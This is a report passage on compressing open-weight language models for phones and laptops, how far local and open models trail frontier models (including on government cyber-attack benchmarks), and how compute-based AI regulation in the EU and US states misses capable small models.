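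### Where the accuracy goes

Models stored at more than about 3 bits per parameter lose very little accuracy. PrismML ran 15 benchmarks on Qwen3.6-27B, and the average score was 85.07 at 16 bits and 84.99 for a version labelled "4-bit". These labels are often too low, because many versions keep some parts at higher precision. The "4-bit" version uses 5.2 bits per parameter on average, and another labelled "2-bit" uses 2.8.

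The 2.8-bit version shows why a quick test can be misleading. It scored 88.9 on MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, compared with 93.4 for the original. On the AIME 2026 mathematics problems, which require long reasoning, the score fell from 93.3 to 57.5. Sukthanker and Cameron found the same pattern when they left out parts of their method for Qwen3-1.7B. The average on seven standard tests stayed between 53.7 and 54.8, but the score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 43.0 to between 28.4 and 37.0. A multiple-choice test may need only one good prediction, while one bad step among thousands of tokens can ruin a long solution.

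Larger models seem to withstand compression better. With the full method, a 14-billion-parameter model shrank from 29.5 to 3.74 GB, and its score on the same problems fell only from 97.5 to 94.8, though that means it made about twice as many mistakes.

### What Bonsai 27B lost

PrismML says its 1-bit version keeps 90% of the original model's performance and its ternary version 95%. The table shows the company's scores.

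| Category | Qwen3.6-27B | Ternary | 1-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 95.3 | 93.4 | 91.7 |
| Coding | 88.7 | 86.0 | 81.9 |
| Tool use | 80.0 | 74.0 | 66.0 |
| Instruction following | 78.4 | 71.8 | 65.8 |
| Knowledge | 83.1 | 77.0 | 73.4 |
| Vision | 72.6 | 65.2 | 59.6 |

Tool use, instruction following and vision lost the most points. PrismML calls mathematics and coding "nearly untouched", but the original model made few mistakes in those categories. In mathematics, the failure rate rose from 4.7% for the original to 8.3% for the 1-bit version, an increase of more than three quarters. Failures rose by 70% in tool use and by just under half in vision. Compression therefore harmed every category, and the drop in mathematics is small mostly because good models score close to 100% on the test.

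Some loss of knowledge may be unavoidable. Li cited experiments suggesting that models can store at least 2 bits of information per parameter. If the original model used that capacity fully, a file with 1.125 bits per parameter can't hold all of that information.

*Fewer Bits, More Tries* (Galanti, Susskind and Malach, 2026) tested the 1-bit version on four sets of short programming tasks, independently of PrismML. All three authors work at Apple, and The Decoder reports that Apple is testing PrismML's technology. The last two columns show how often at least one of 50 attempts was correct.

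| Benchmark | Original, one attempt | 1-bit, one attempt | Original, any of 50 | 1-bit, any of 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 89.3 | 85.5 | 98.2 | 98.2 |
| MBPP+ | 77.2 | 68.9 | 88.6 | 87.3 |
| LiveCodeBench | 16.8 | 14.6 | 34.3 | 35.4 |
| BigCodeBench | 26.7 | 19.2 | 70.8 | 72.3 |

The compressed model gets fewer answers right on the first attempt but can still solve nearly all the same problems. With tests to pick out a working program, it needed two to four attempts to match one attempt by the original. Four attempts by the 1-bit model took longer than one by the original on a Mac with an M3 Max chip, but less time on one with an M5 Pro, which does more arithmetic for each byte it reads. Both Macs had 64 GB of memory, enough for the 16-bit original, so PrismML's statement that neither the original nor a 4-bit version fits on a laptop is true only of laptops with less memory.

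The same approach can replace a larger model. On both Macs, a 7-billion-parameter coding model needed two to four attempts to match a single attempt by the 14-billion-parameter version, and it was still faster. The results depend on good tests, though. With 50 attempts, a 4-bit version of the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.5% on BigCodeBench using tests it wrote itself, compared with 67.9% when it could use some of the benchmark's tests.

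These experiments covered short programs, and compression does more damage on long tasks. In September 2026, PrismML's *Introducing Bonsai 2 27B* announced a ternary model based on the newer Qwen3.8 27B, reported that it kept 98.2% of the original's performance, and called it practically "lossless". Two months later, PrismML's *Introducing Ternary Bonsai 2.5 27B* published results on harder tasks that contradict that description. The first three rows below cover software and command-line work, AppWorld covers tasks across several simulated apps, and LiveCodeBench covers short programming problems.

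| Benchmark | Qwen3.8 27B | Bonsai 2 | Bonsai 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 70.8 | 52.8 | 60.1 |
| DeepSWE | 30.1 | 0 | 27 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 80.6 | 60.8 | 75.6 |
| AppWorld | 93.2 | 51.2 | 90.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 87.6 | 83.8 | 83.0 |

Bonsai 2 lost less than four points on the short problems but 42 on AppWorld. Small errors can produce such a difference by compounding over many steps. On a 30-step task where any mistake causes failure, a drop in the success rate per step from 99.8% to 97.8% would lower the chance of finishing from 94% to 51%.

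Bonsai 2.5 recovers most of the loss at the same size, so 1.7 bits per parameter doesn't seem to rule out long tasks. PrismML says it worked on long sequences of tool calls and reduced the previous model's excessive reasoning and repetitive loops. The measurements are still the company's own, and its September claim is a reason to wait for outside tests. PrismML's tables also leave out a 9-billion-parameter model at 5.2 bits, which takes about 5.9 GB, the same as Bonsai 2.5 in theory. Comparing the two would show whether many imprecise parameters are better than fewer precise ones.

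### What people can run at the end of 2026

Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6 are the main open-weight families in this range. The table gives file sizes without working memory.

| Model | Parameters | Active | File | Suitable device |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonsai 27B, 1-bit | 27 billion | all | 3.9 GB | Phone with 12 GB |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 8 billion | 4.5 billion | 4.6 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
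| Bonsai 27B, ternary | 27 billion | all | 7.2 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 12B | 12 billion | all | 7.2 GB | Laptop with 16 GB |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 25 billion | 3.8 billion | 14.6 GB | Laptop or card with 24 GB |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 27 billion | all | 17.6 GB | Card with 24 GB |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 3 billion | 19.4 GB | Card with 24 GB |
| Gemma 4 31B | 31 billion | all | 23.3 GB | Card with 32 GB |

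Long texts may need a larger device. Qwen3.6-27B uses about 19.6 GB of memory with 10,000 tokens of text but 25.6 GB with 100,000, which is too much for a 24 GB card unless the cache is compressed. For smaller devices, PrismML (2026) added ternary models with 2, 4 and 9 billion parameters in October.

Many people already have a local model without having chosen one. Microsoft includes a small model called Phi Silica in Windows laptops that have a dedicated AI chip. Apple's most capable on-device model needs an iPhone with at least 12 GB of memory. Google's Chrome browser can download a small model, Gemini Nano, for websites to use.

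A small test on a MacBook in late 2026 compared the Gemma 4 E4B, 12B and 26B models at 4 bits. All three correctly answered at least 13 of 14 questions about when and how to call a tool, and extracted at least 39 of 40 facts from sentences. Without reasoning, each wrote 9 or 10 of 10 short JavaScript functions correctly. Across the 87 checks that all three models ran, their totals differed by no more than four, with or without reasoning, so the larger models had little advantage on these easy tasks.

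The models did worse on more exact work. Without reasoning, the smallest model passed five of eight database queries and two of six tests of text-matching patterns. With reasoning, it passed all eight queries but only three of the pattern tests. But reasoning made code worse. The largest model wrote all ten functions correctly in 51 seconds without reasoning, but took 14 minutes and got only five right with it. The test is too small to rank the models, but it suggests that users should try both settings on their own tasks and test a local model's code before relying on it.

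### Sending the hard steps to a server

A device can handle some requests itself and send others to a data centre. Apple runs simple requests on the phone and complex ones on Nvidia chips in its own data centres. Perplexity's Mac app has a similar "hybrid compute" feature. It uses Lily, software the company wrote specifically to run Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on Apple chips. Perplexity says Lily generated text up to 1.32 times as fast as Apple's general-purpose software. PrismML suggests using a local model for private or routine steps and a frontier model for the hardest ones.

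The software can choose by the type of request, or it can try the local model first and send the task to the server if the answer fails a check. In the second design, the overall chance of a correct answer is

s + (1 − s) × c × F

where s is the local model's success rate, c is the share of its mistakes that the check catches, and F is the server model's success rate on the tasks it receives. This assumes that the check never rejects a correct answer. With s at 75% and F at 95%, a perfect check gives 99% correct answers while sending only a quarter of the tasks to the server. If the check catches only half the mistakes, the result is 87%.

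Program tests can make c high. For factual questions, c is likely to be much lower if the local model has to judge its own answers, since some small models, such as Google's smaller Gemma versions, usually guess when they lack the answer. Long tasks are also hard to divide between the local and server models. If the local model makes an early mistake, the server model may have to redo most of the work, and it needs the earlier text to continue, including any private files in it.

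Memory prices affect how much work it makes sense to do on the device. They rose steeply from late 2025 as AI data centres bought more of the supply. At an illustrative $10 per gigabyte, a 7.2 GB model needs about $100 less memory per device than a 17.6 GB one, so higher prices make strong compression more attractive. They also favour servers, because one copy of a model in a data centre can serve many people at once, while every phone or laptop needs its own.

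## How far local models trail the frontier, and whether the gap closes

In 2025 and early 2026, the best models that fit on one gaming graphics card matched frontier models released roughly six months to a year earlier. The best open-weight models of any size, many of which need a server, trailed the frontier by about four to seven months. In theory, such gaps eventually close on tests with a maximum score, but they can keep growing when measured by the length of task a model can complete.

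### Models that fit on one gaming card

In August 2025, Epoch AI estimated how far local models trail the frontier on four measures. One, LM Arena, is a site where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into Elo ratings, as in chess.

| Measure | Average lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index | 6.3 months |
| MMLU-Pro | 7.3 months |
| GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA | 7.4 months |
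| LM Arena | 12.4 months |

The first three figures are not independent, because the Artificial Analysis index includes the other two tests.

Epoch AI limited small models to 28 billion parameters for the 24 GB RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the 32 GB RTX 5090. At 4 bits, 40 billion parameters take about 21.6 GB. A cache for 8,000 tokens adds 7.1 GB and other software 2.1 GB, for a total of 30.8 GB. For each measure, Epoch fitted one straight line to the best frontier models' scores over time and another to the best small models' scores. The lag is the average time between the two lines.

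LG's EXAONE 4.0 32B, from July 2025, nearly matched OpenAI's o1, from just over seven months earlier. EXAONE scored 74 on GPQA Diamond, 82 on MMLU-Pro and 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, while o1 scored 75, 84 and 52.

Epoch AI warns that developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks, so the lag in ordinary use may be longer. The longer lag on LM Arena fits this explanation, since its users ask their own questions. But their votes also reflect tone and layout, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of benchmark tuning.

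The estimate also understated the memory that reasoning models need, since they could average 20,000 tokens per answer. By Epoch's figures, the cache for that much text would leave room for only about 25 billion parameters on an RTX 5090. Newer designs have eased this problem, and Qwen3.6-27B, for example, needs only about 1.4 GB of cache for 20,000 tokens.

Local models can also run on machines much more expensive than a gaming PC. Hugging Face's comparison of laptop models assumes a MacBook Pro with 128 GB of memory, which in May 2026 could run a version of DeepSeek V4 Flash with some of its weights compressed to 2 bits. Models that run on that laptop would probably trail the frontier by less time than models that run on a 32 GB card.

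### A rough update for 2026

Scores that Epoch AI published in May 2026 allow a rough update, though this compares single models and is not Epoch's own estimate of the lag. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which Alibaba released in February 2026, scores 144.9 on Epoch's capability index. That is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0), released 12 months earlier, and OpenAI's o3 (147.3), released 10 months earlier. The small model therefore trailed the frontier by about 10 to 12 months.

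The difference in points implies a similar lag. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the highest-scoring model released by that date, scores 156.6, nearly 12 points more than the Qwen model. At the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year, that is 10 months of progress. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B was a little over a year behind Gemini 2.5 Pro.

These figures are imprecise. The error band for the February model runs from 141.0 to 151.4. Epoch also tested the version that Alibaba hosts, not a compressed file on a gaming card. Nothing in these figures suggests that the lag is shrinking, but we can't conclude that it has grown either, because the 2025 estimate used different measures.

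LM Arena ratings are the main evidence that small models were catching up. Up to August 2025, models that fit on a gaming graphics card gained about 125 Elo points a year, while frontier models gained about 80. The best small model in Epoch's data, a version of Qwen3 30B-A3B, was rated 1,382, and GPT-5 was rated 1,461. By the Elo formula, users would prefer GPT-5's answer to the small model's about 61% of the time.

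### Open-weight models of any size

The lag is shorter for open-weight models of any size. Epoch AI found that the best ones trailed the frontier by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its previous estimate, from October 2025, was three months.

The four-month figure depends on a lenient definition of catching up. Epoch recalculated the index many times, each time with a random sample of the benchmark scores. An open model counted as level with an earlier frontier model if it came out ahead in at least 5% of these recalculations. If the open model's best-estimate score had to be higher than the frontier model's, the average lag would be six months. The average difference of 8 index points also suggests a longer lag, since the frontier takes about seven months to gain that much.

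The true lag could be longer for two other reasons. Open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't train on, and closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two, but it describes its data as imperfect. People with private tests often run open models through outside hosting companies, and poor hosting can lower a model's score.

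The lag also varies by skill. Open-weight models trail the frontier by about seven months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photos of IKEA furniture being assembled, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

None of these figures applies to a home computer. Moonshot's Kimi K3, an open-weight model from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the investor Tunguz. At 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 1,500 GB, more than 45 times the memory of an RTX 5090, so few people own a machine that can run it.

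Local models therefore trail the frontier by two delays, the time open developers take to match closed ones and the time it then takes to fit similar capability into a much smaller model. In the May 2026 index, the open-weight Qwen3-235B-A22B from July 2025 scores 145.8, about the same as Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which came out seven months later with about a seventh of the parameters.

### The lag in cyber attack

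General indexes don't always show how models perform on the capabilities that governments worry about most. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested models on cyber attacks since 2023. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the best open-weight models 4 to 7 months behind the frontier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025.

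One of AISI's two kinds of test was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption, with five attempts at each. On these, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

The other kind was a simulated network that the model had to attack from start to finish. One of these attacks has 32 steps across about 20 computers and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released just under seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't a leading model for cyber attack even when it came out.

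Both open models were further behind on the long attack than on the short tasks. This is consistent with small errors compounding over many steps, but AISI considers its network results weaker evidence because it has few networks, which also lack active defenders. AISI didn't tune its setup to the open models, so it probably underestimates them slightly.

The comparison gives each model the same number of tokens, not the same amount of money. At advertised prices, a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with either Claude model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Claude. The extra attempts could shorten the lag on tasks where success is easy to recognise, but they help little if the model always gets stuck at the same step.

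AISI does not predict that the lag will stay this short. In April 2026, the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had seen, while the open models it tested had matched only earlier closed models. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on other organisations' data, puts the general lag of open models at four to eight months, after two years of narrowing.

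| Estimate | Models | Measured on | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, August 2025 | Fit on one gaming card | Four general measures | 6–12 |
| Single-model comparison, February 2026 | Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | Epoch AI's index | 10–12 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight, any size | Epoch AI's index | 4, or 6 with strict matching |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open-weight, any size | Cyber attack | 4–7 |

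None of these studies measured how far models that run on a gaming PC trail the frontier in cyber attack. AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months is for larger open models. If small models trail those in cyber attack by as much as they do on Epoch's index, the local lag would be around a year.

### The argument that capabilities converge

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the diminishing returns to compute will eventually cancel the advantage of the richest developers. They compare a frontier developer whose spending on training grows every year with one whose budget stays at $1,000. Both benefit from better chips and algorithms. After t years, the difference in loss between their models is

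gap = A × (s^t × C₀)^(−α) − A × ((s × g)^t × C₀)^(−α)

where C₀ is the compute both developers start with and A and α come from a scaling law. Better chips and algorithms multiply what each dollar buys by s every year, and the frontier developer multiplies its spending by g.

Dividing the gap by the initial reducible loss, meaning the loss above the floor, removes A and C₀ and leaves

s^(−αt) − (s × g)^(−αt)

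The table uses round numbers close to the paper's (s = 4, g = 4, α = 0.154). The middle columns show how much of the initial reducible loss remains for each developer's model.

| Years | Fixed budget | Frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.808 | 0.652 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.527 | 0.278 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.118 | 0.23 |
| 10 | 0.118 | 0.014 | 0.10 |

After ten years, the frontier developer uses about a million times as much compute as the other, but the gap in loss is smaller than it was after one year. The gap is widest after

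ln(ln(s × g) / ln s) / (α × ln g)

years, which is 3.2 with these numbers. With the paper's own values (3.9 for s, 3.6 for g and 0.155 for α), it is 3.3. Murray, in *The rise of smaller ‘meek models’ could democratize AI systems*, gives roughly five years for the same simulation, which doesn't match the formula. The timing depends heavily on the scaling law. With the smaller exponent that Kaplan and colleagues found, the peak comes after about ten years.

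A small gap in loss can be easy to notice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much human-written text an ideal judge would need to tell, with a 5% chance of error, which of two models predicts it better. By their formula, the judge needs about 13 tokens for a gap of 0.2 and 265 tokens, less than a page, for a gap of 0.01.

Their main case also differs from the situation of local users because it assumes a developer with a fixed budget. Such a developer falls further behind in time even while the gap in loss shrinks. In the table, it needs ten years to reach the loss that the frontier developer reached in five, so its lag grows by six months every year. Local models have stayed within roughly a year of the frontier because the companies that make them, such as Alibaba and Google, are not limited to small training budgets. Epoch AI credits the short lag to open developers' growing use of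 compute, to distillation and to better gaming cards. The lag could grow if those companies stopped publishing their small models or could no longer distil from better ones.

Gundlach and colleagues also consider a user who spends a fixed amount on each token, which is closer to a local user's position. They assume the same money runs a model with nine times the effective size each year. Under the scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues, a model nine times larger should also train on nine times as much text, so each year's gain corresponds to 81 times the training compute. The frontier's effective compute grows only about 14-fold a year in Gundlach and colleagues' model, so this user soon catches up.

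This version is too optimistic for someone with a fixed amount of memory. The ninefold figure comes from falling prices, which also reflect cheaper chips and competition. Better training has greatly reduced the model size needed for reasoning, but Li found almost no such reduction for obscure facts.

In the paper's own data, the gap in MMLU-Pro scores between the best model overall and the best model priced at $0.50 to $1 per million tokens shrank sharply. But when the researchers grouped models by parameter count, which is more relevant to local models, the gap seemed constant or even growing, though they call that result inconclusive.

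### Why the answer depends on the measure

A year later, Fogelson and colleagues, who include Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, revised the argument. They prove that the gap always closes on a measure with a maximum score, provided that more compute never lowers the score. As a developer's compute grows without limit, its score approaches some level at or below the maximum. A developer whose compute grows more slowly approaches the same level later, so the difference between them shrinks to zero. The proof doesn't establish how long this takes, and the gap usually widens first.

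The gap can also close on a measure without a maximum, but only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, the logarithm of the logarithm of compute. The proof also requires the growth to be fairly regular. In the example above, the frontier developer's compute grows 16-fold a year and the other's fourfold. The logarithm of the first approaches twice the logarithm of the second, so the difference between the logarithms keeps growing. Taking the logarithm again turns this ratio of two into a constant difference of about 0.3, so a measure that grows exactly like log log C leaves a permanent gap of fixed size.

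Few useful measures grow as slowly as log log C, which increases by only 0.3 when compute rises from 10²⁴ to 10⁴⁸ FLOP. In practice, the main question is whether the measure has a maximum.

The same model can do well on both kinds of measure. Accuracy can't exceed 100%, but engineers often count reliability in nines, where 99% is two nines and 99.9% is three. Each extra nine means a tenth as many errors, and the number of nines has no upper limit. If errors fall in proportion to the reducible loss, an extra nine takes about 3 million times as much compute. At the growth rates in the example, the frontier developer gains a nine every 5.4 years and the fixed-budget developer every 10.8 years, so the gap between them in nines grows even as their accuracies converge.

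Fogelson and colleagues illustrate the same difference with two software engineers, one who checks short pieces of work and one who wants ever longer tasks completed. Suppose both developers' models start with a 10% chance of error at each step, and that chance falls with the reducible loss in the example. The engineer who checks regularly would get the success rates for ten-step tasks shown in the middle columns. The other engineer would care about how many steps each model can complete half the time, shown in the last two columns.

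| Year | Ten steps, fixed budget | Ten steps, frontier | Longest task, fixed budget | Longest task, frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 35% | 35% | 7 | 7 |
| 5 | 70% | 89% | 20 | 58 |
| 10 | 89% | 99% | 58 | 495 |
| 20 | 99% | almost 100% | 495 | about 35,000 |

For the engineer who checks every ten steps, the frontier model's lead shrinks from 18 percentage points after five years to about one point after twenty. For the other engineer, the lead grows from 38 steps to more than 30,000. The example probably understates how quickly task lengths grow, because its frontier model takes about 19 months to double the length of task it can complete, and real models have recently been much faster.

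In chess, any cheap smartphone can now beat the world champion, so a stronger program is no use to someone who only wants to beat people. It still matters in a match between two programs. The proof about bounded measures does not cover contests like this, because the reward depends on who is ahead, and even a tiny lead can win a contract or a race.

The conclusions also depend on assumptions about developers. If revenue stops paying for ever larger training runs, the difference in compute may stop growing. If frontier companies keep more of their methods secret, smaller developers will improve more slowly. Fogelson and colleagues show that this slowdown would delay convergence on bounded measures but not prevent it, as long as some shared progress continues.

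### Cyber attack, persuasion and research

For some kinds of cyber attack, better models stop helping much beyond a certain point. Once a model can reliably exploit a known flaw in unpatched software, a better one adds little for an attacker who needs only that. A local model could later provide the same ability, even if the frontier's lead grew. There is no such limit on the number of targets, the speed of an attack or the ability to adapt to defenders, and the effect of improving these depends on how good the defence is.

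The data show progress on both kinds of measure. GLM-5.2 trailed the frontier by four months in its success rate on AISI's short tasks, a bounded measure. AISI also estimates the length of cyber task that frontier models complete 80% of the time. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that in February 2026 AISI estimated that this length doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, a model four months behind can complete tasks a little over half as long as the frontier's, a model seven months behind about a third as long, and a model a year behind about a sixth as long. If the lag stays constant, these fractions do too, but the difference in hours keeps growing.

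Persuasion is harder to classify. The share of an audience that changes its mind can't exceed 100% and probably levels off much lower, so local models should eventually come close to frontier models on that measure. But when two campaigns compete for the same voters, the better persuader may keep an advantage however good both become. Fogelson and colleagues mention that persuasiveness could be unbounded but give no measurements. LM Arena offers only indirect evidence, because it measures which answers people prefer, not whether those answers change their minds.

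Exams on scientific knowledge have a maximum score, and small models are already close to it. Qwen3.5's 27-billion-parameter version scores 85.5% on GPQA, so no frontier model can lead it by more than 14.5 points. An independent research project can take months, with no obvious limit on its length or difficulty. Researchers also compete to be first to a discovery, so even a short lag may matter. The evidence on long tasks is thin, but results from AISI's simulated networks and the failures of small models on long plans suggest that a high exam score overstates how close a local model is to doing research alone.

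## What compute-based regulation misses when small models are capable

The strictest duties in several AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of compute. Legislators chose this measure when the most capable models were usually those trained with the most compute. Some models that fit on a gaming graphics card now outscore older models that took far more compute to train, yet they fall below the thresholds in both Europe and California. Defenders of the thresholds reply that the rules only need to identify the developers likely to reach a dangerous capability first.

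### Why regulators chose training compute

In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argue that training compute is the best available measure for deciding which models need a closer look. More training compute generally brings lower loss and greater capability. A developer can calculate the figure cheaply before training starts, and a company that rents out chips can check it without learning how the model works. Compute is also expensive, so a high threshold spares small firms. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold usually ends up with a weaker model.

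The hardware is also hard to hide. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let developers estimate training compute as

C = N × L × H × U

where N is the number of chips, L the training time in seconds, H the peak number of operations each chip can do per second, and U the share of that peak it reaches in practice. An Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, has a peak of about 989 trillion operations per second, and the guidelines assume it reaches half of that. One such chip would need about 640 years to do 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount at which the European Union's strictest duties begin. With 8,000 chips, it takes 29 days.

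Running a finished model takes so little computation that nobody could detect it by tracking compute. A laptop running a 27-billion-parameter model at 26 tokens per second for a whole year would perform about 4.4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, less than 1/200,000 of the European threshold.

### The rules and what triggers them

| Rule | Trigger | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | About 10²³ FLOP, for models that generate language, or images or video from text | Technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
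| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, or a decision by the Commission | Notification, model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |
| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Transparency reports and incident reports, plus a published safety framework for the larger developers |
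| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Largely the same as California's | Similar to California's |
| US chip export controls | A chip's performance and its destination | An export licence |

A 2023 US executive order also required developers to report models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Unlike the other rules, the export controls limit who can buy powerful chips and don't depend on what any particular model can do.

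The European threshold creates a presumption that a developer can contest. The developer must estimate the model's total training compute before the main training run and notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will pass 10²⁵ FLOP. It can then argue that the model is not among the most advanced, but it can't escape the duties by pointing to safeguards it has added. The Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026.

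The European Union set its threshold in 2023, and the number is unchanged in the July 2026 version of the law on the European Commission's *Article 51* page. In April, Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models would probably exceed it in the following months. Experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one. Raising the threshold would reduce the number of models to supervise and leave small models further below it.

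The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. Under the guidelines, this level rises as the best models improve. A small model that catches up with a frontier model from a year earlier therefore doesn't meet the definition, even if the older model did when it was new. Yet if the older model could help someone write malicious software, the small model may be able to do so too.

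### A capable small model below the threshold

Alibaba reported that it trained its Qwen3 models, from 2025, on 36 trillion tokens. If a dense model with 27 billion parameters, the size of Qwen3.6-27B, trained on the same amount of text, pretraining would take

6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP

This training compute is 58% of the European threshold and about 6% of California's. Newer models may well have trained on more text, but a model of this size would need about 62 trillion tokens to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Even a model with 40 billion parameters, the upper end of what fits on a gaming card, would stay below that threshold if trained on 36 trillion tokens.

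Mixture-of-experts models are much further below the European threshold. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has 3 billion active parameters, so training it on the same amount of text would take about 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, took about 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, assuming 15 trillion training tokens. By these estimates, Llama used more than 50 times as much compute and is above the threshold, yet Alibaba's Qwen model scores 16 points higher on Epoch AI's capability index.

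Both Alibaba models would exceed 10²³ FLOP, so they should count as general-purpose models in Europe. The duties at that level are light, and open-weight models under a suitable free licence are exempt from most of the documentation requirements. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data, but neither requirement concerns dangerous capabilities.

These estimates cover only pretraining, but the European threshold also counts compute used in later training. The 27-billion-parameter model would cross it if later training used about 70% as much compute as pretraining. Reinforcement learning has raised the share of compute that goes into later training, so future small models could cross the threshold without becoming larger.

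### How other sources of capability escape the count

Distillation transfers capability from a larger model to a smaller one. Under the Commission's guidelines, the smaller model's developer doesn't have to count the compute used to train the larger model. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP could therefore help produce one whose own total is below 10²⁵ FLOP.

The developer must count the compute used to generate synthetic training text, including text it throws away, unless the text is publicly available. Suppose a teacher with 200 billion active parameters writes 10 trillion tokens and the developer keeps the best tenth. At two operations per active parameter for each token, generating the text takes 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This brings the total for the 27-billion-parameter example to 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, just under the threshold. A teacher with 17 billion active parameters, like the largest Qwen3.5 model,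 would add less than a tenth as much. A developer who collects answers from a competitor's closed model would have to guess the teacher's size.

The bill that New York legislators passed in 2025 addressed distillation more directly, by covering models distilled from a frontier model if the compute for distilling them cost more than $5 million. This closes part of the gap, but regulators need a way to find out which model a developer distilled from.

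Other companies can also change a model after its release. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute for the modification. For the 27-billion-parameter example, that would mean training on about 12 trillion more tokens. Retraining it on 1 trillion tokens would use less than 3% of the original compute. Yet Heim and Koessler cite estimates that fine-tuning and other improvements after pretraining can help as much as multiplying training compute by 5 to 20. A rule based on the compute used to modify a model will therefore miss many large changes in capability.

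The guidelines treat a company's changes to its own models more strictly. Later versions from the same pretraining run legally count as the same model. A company that builds on existing parameters, for example by merging models, also has to count the compute that trained them. Compression by an outside company such as PrismML adds little compute to the count, although it can make a server model small enough for a phone. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) refers to guidelines on the same subject from 18 July 2026, exactly a year after the ones described here. The later date could be a misprint or indicate a revision, so some of these details may have changed.

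*Beyond Training* (2026) points out that the European, American and British approaches to training thresholds all leave out inference compute. Letting DeepSeek-Coder-V2 make repeated attempts more than tripled the share of software bugs it could fix, without changing its training compute. The paper adds that even a detailed proposal for measuring training compute under the AI Act treats enforcement at inference as an open problem.

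Tools and harnesses can change a model's abilities without further training. Better harness settings, for example, helped Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solve many more tasks in a small context window. A user can make such changes long after a regulator has looked at the model. The Commission advises developers who contest their classification to describe the expected use of tools, but this advice applies only to models that have crossed the threshold.

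### Kembery's two paradigms

Kembery contrasts "Big Compute", which relies on large, visible training runs, with the "Proliferation" paradigm. Big Compute helps regulators because the amount of compute indicates in advance what a model may be able to do, and because chips are physical objects that officials can count and withhold. In the Proliferation paradigm, capable models become smaller, easier to hide and easier to improve after release, and developers train them on scattered computers and publish their parameters.

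| | Big Compute | Proliferation |
|---|---|---|
| Who can build capable models | A few rich companies | Many companies and individuals |
| Where training happens | Large data centres | Possibly scattered computers |
| Who holds the parameters | The developer | Anyone who downloads them |
| Where regulators can act | Chips and data centres | Algorithms, data and access to key information |

In 2024, Kembery relied on a projection that the cost of training a model to a fixed level of capability would fall about a thousandfold in five years, or roughly fourfold a year. That rate still looks reasonable, because the computation chips provide per dollar doubled about every two years, and if better methods also cut the computation needed threefold a year, the cost would fall about 4.2-fold a year. Kembery calculated that training a model like Microsoft's small Phi-3 could cost about $83 in 2029,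 assuming its cost per parameter is similar to that of larger models.

He also described a "slipstream effect", in which the largest models help researchers find more efficient algorithms, reducing the compute needed for a dangerous model. But he warned that progress in shrinking models could reach a limit, and that better frontier models could make small models less attractive to build.

Much of his forecast about small, open and augmented models has come true, but it is less clear how much has changed about who can build them. At the H100 speed in the guidelines, training the 27-billion-parameter example would take about 3.3 million chip-hours, or 17 days on 8,000 chips. A capable small model is cheap to run, but training one from scratch still takes a company with access to a data centre. Regulators could find most of these companies, and limits on chip sales could still slow them down,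 but neither measure affects people who have already downloaded the trained model.

### How much computation a fraud campaign needs

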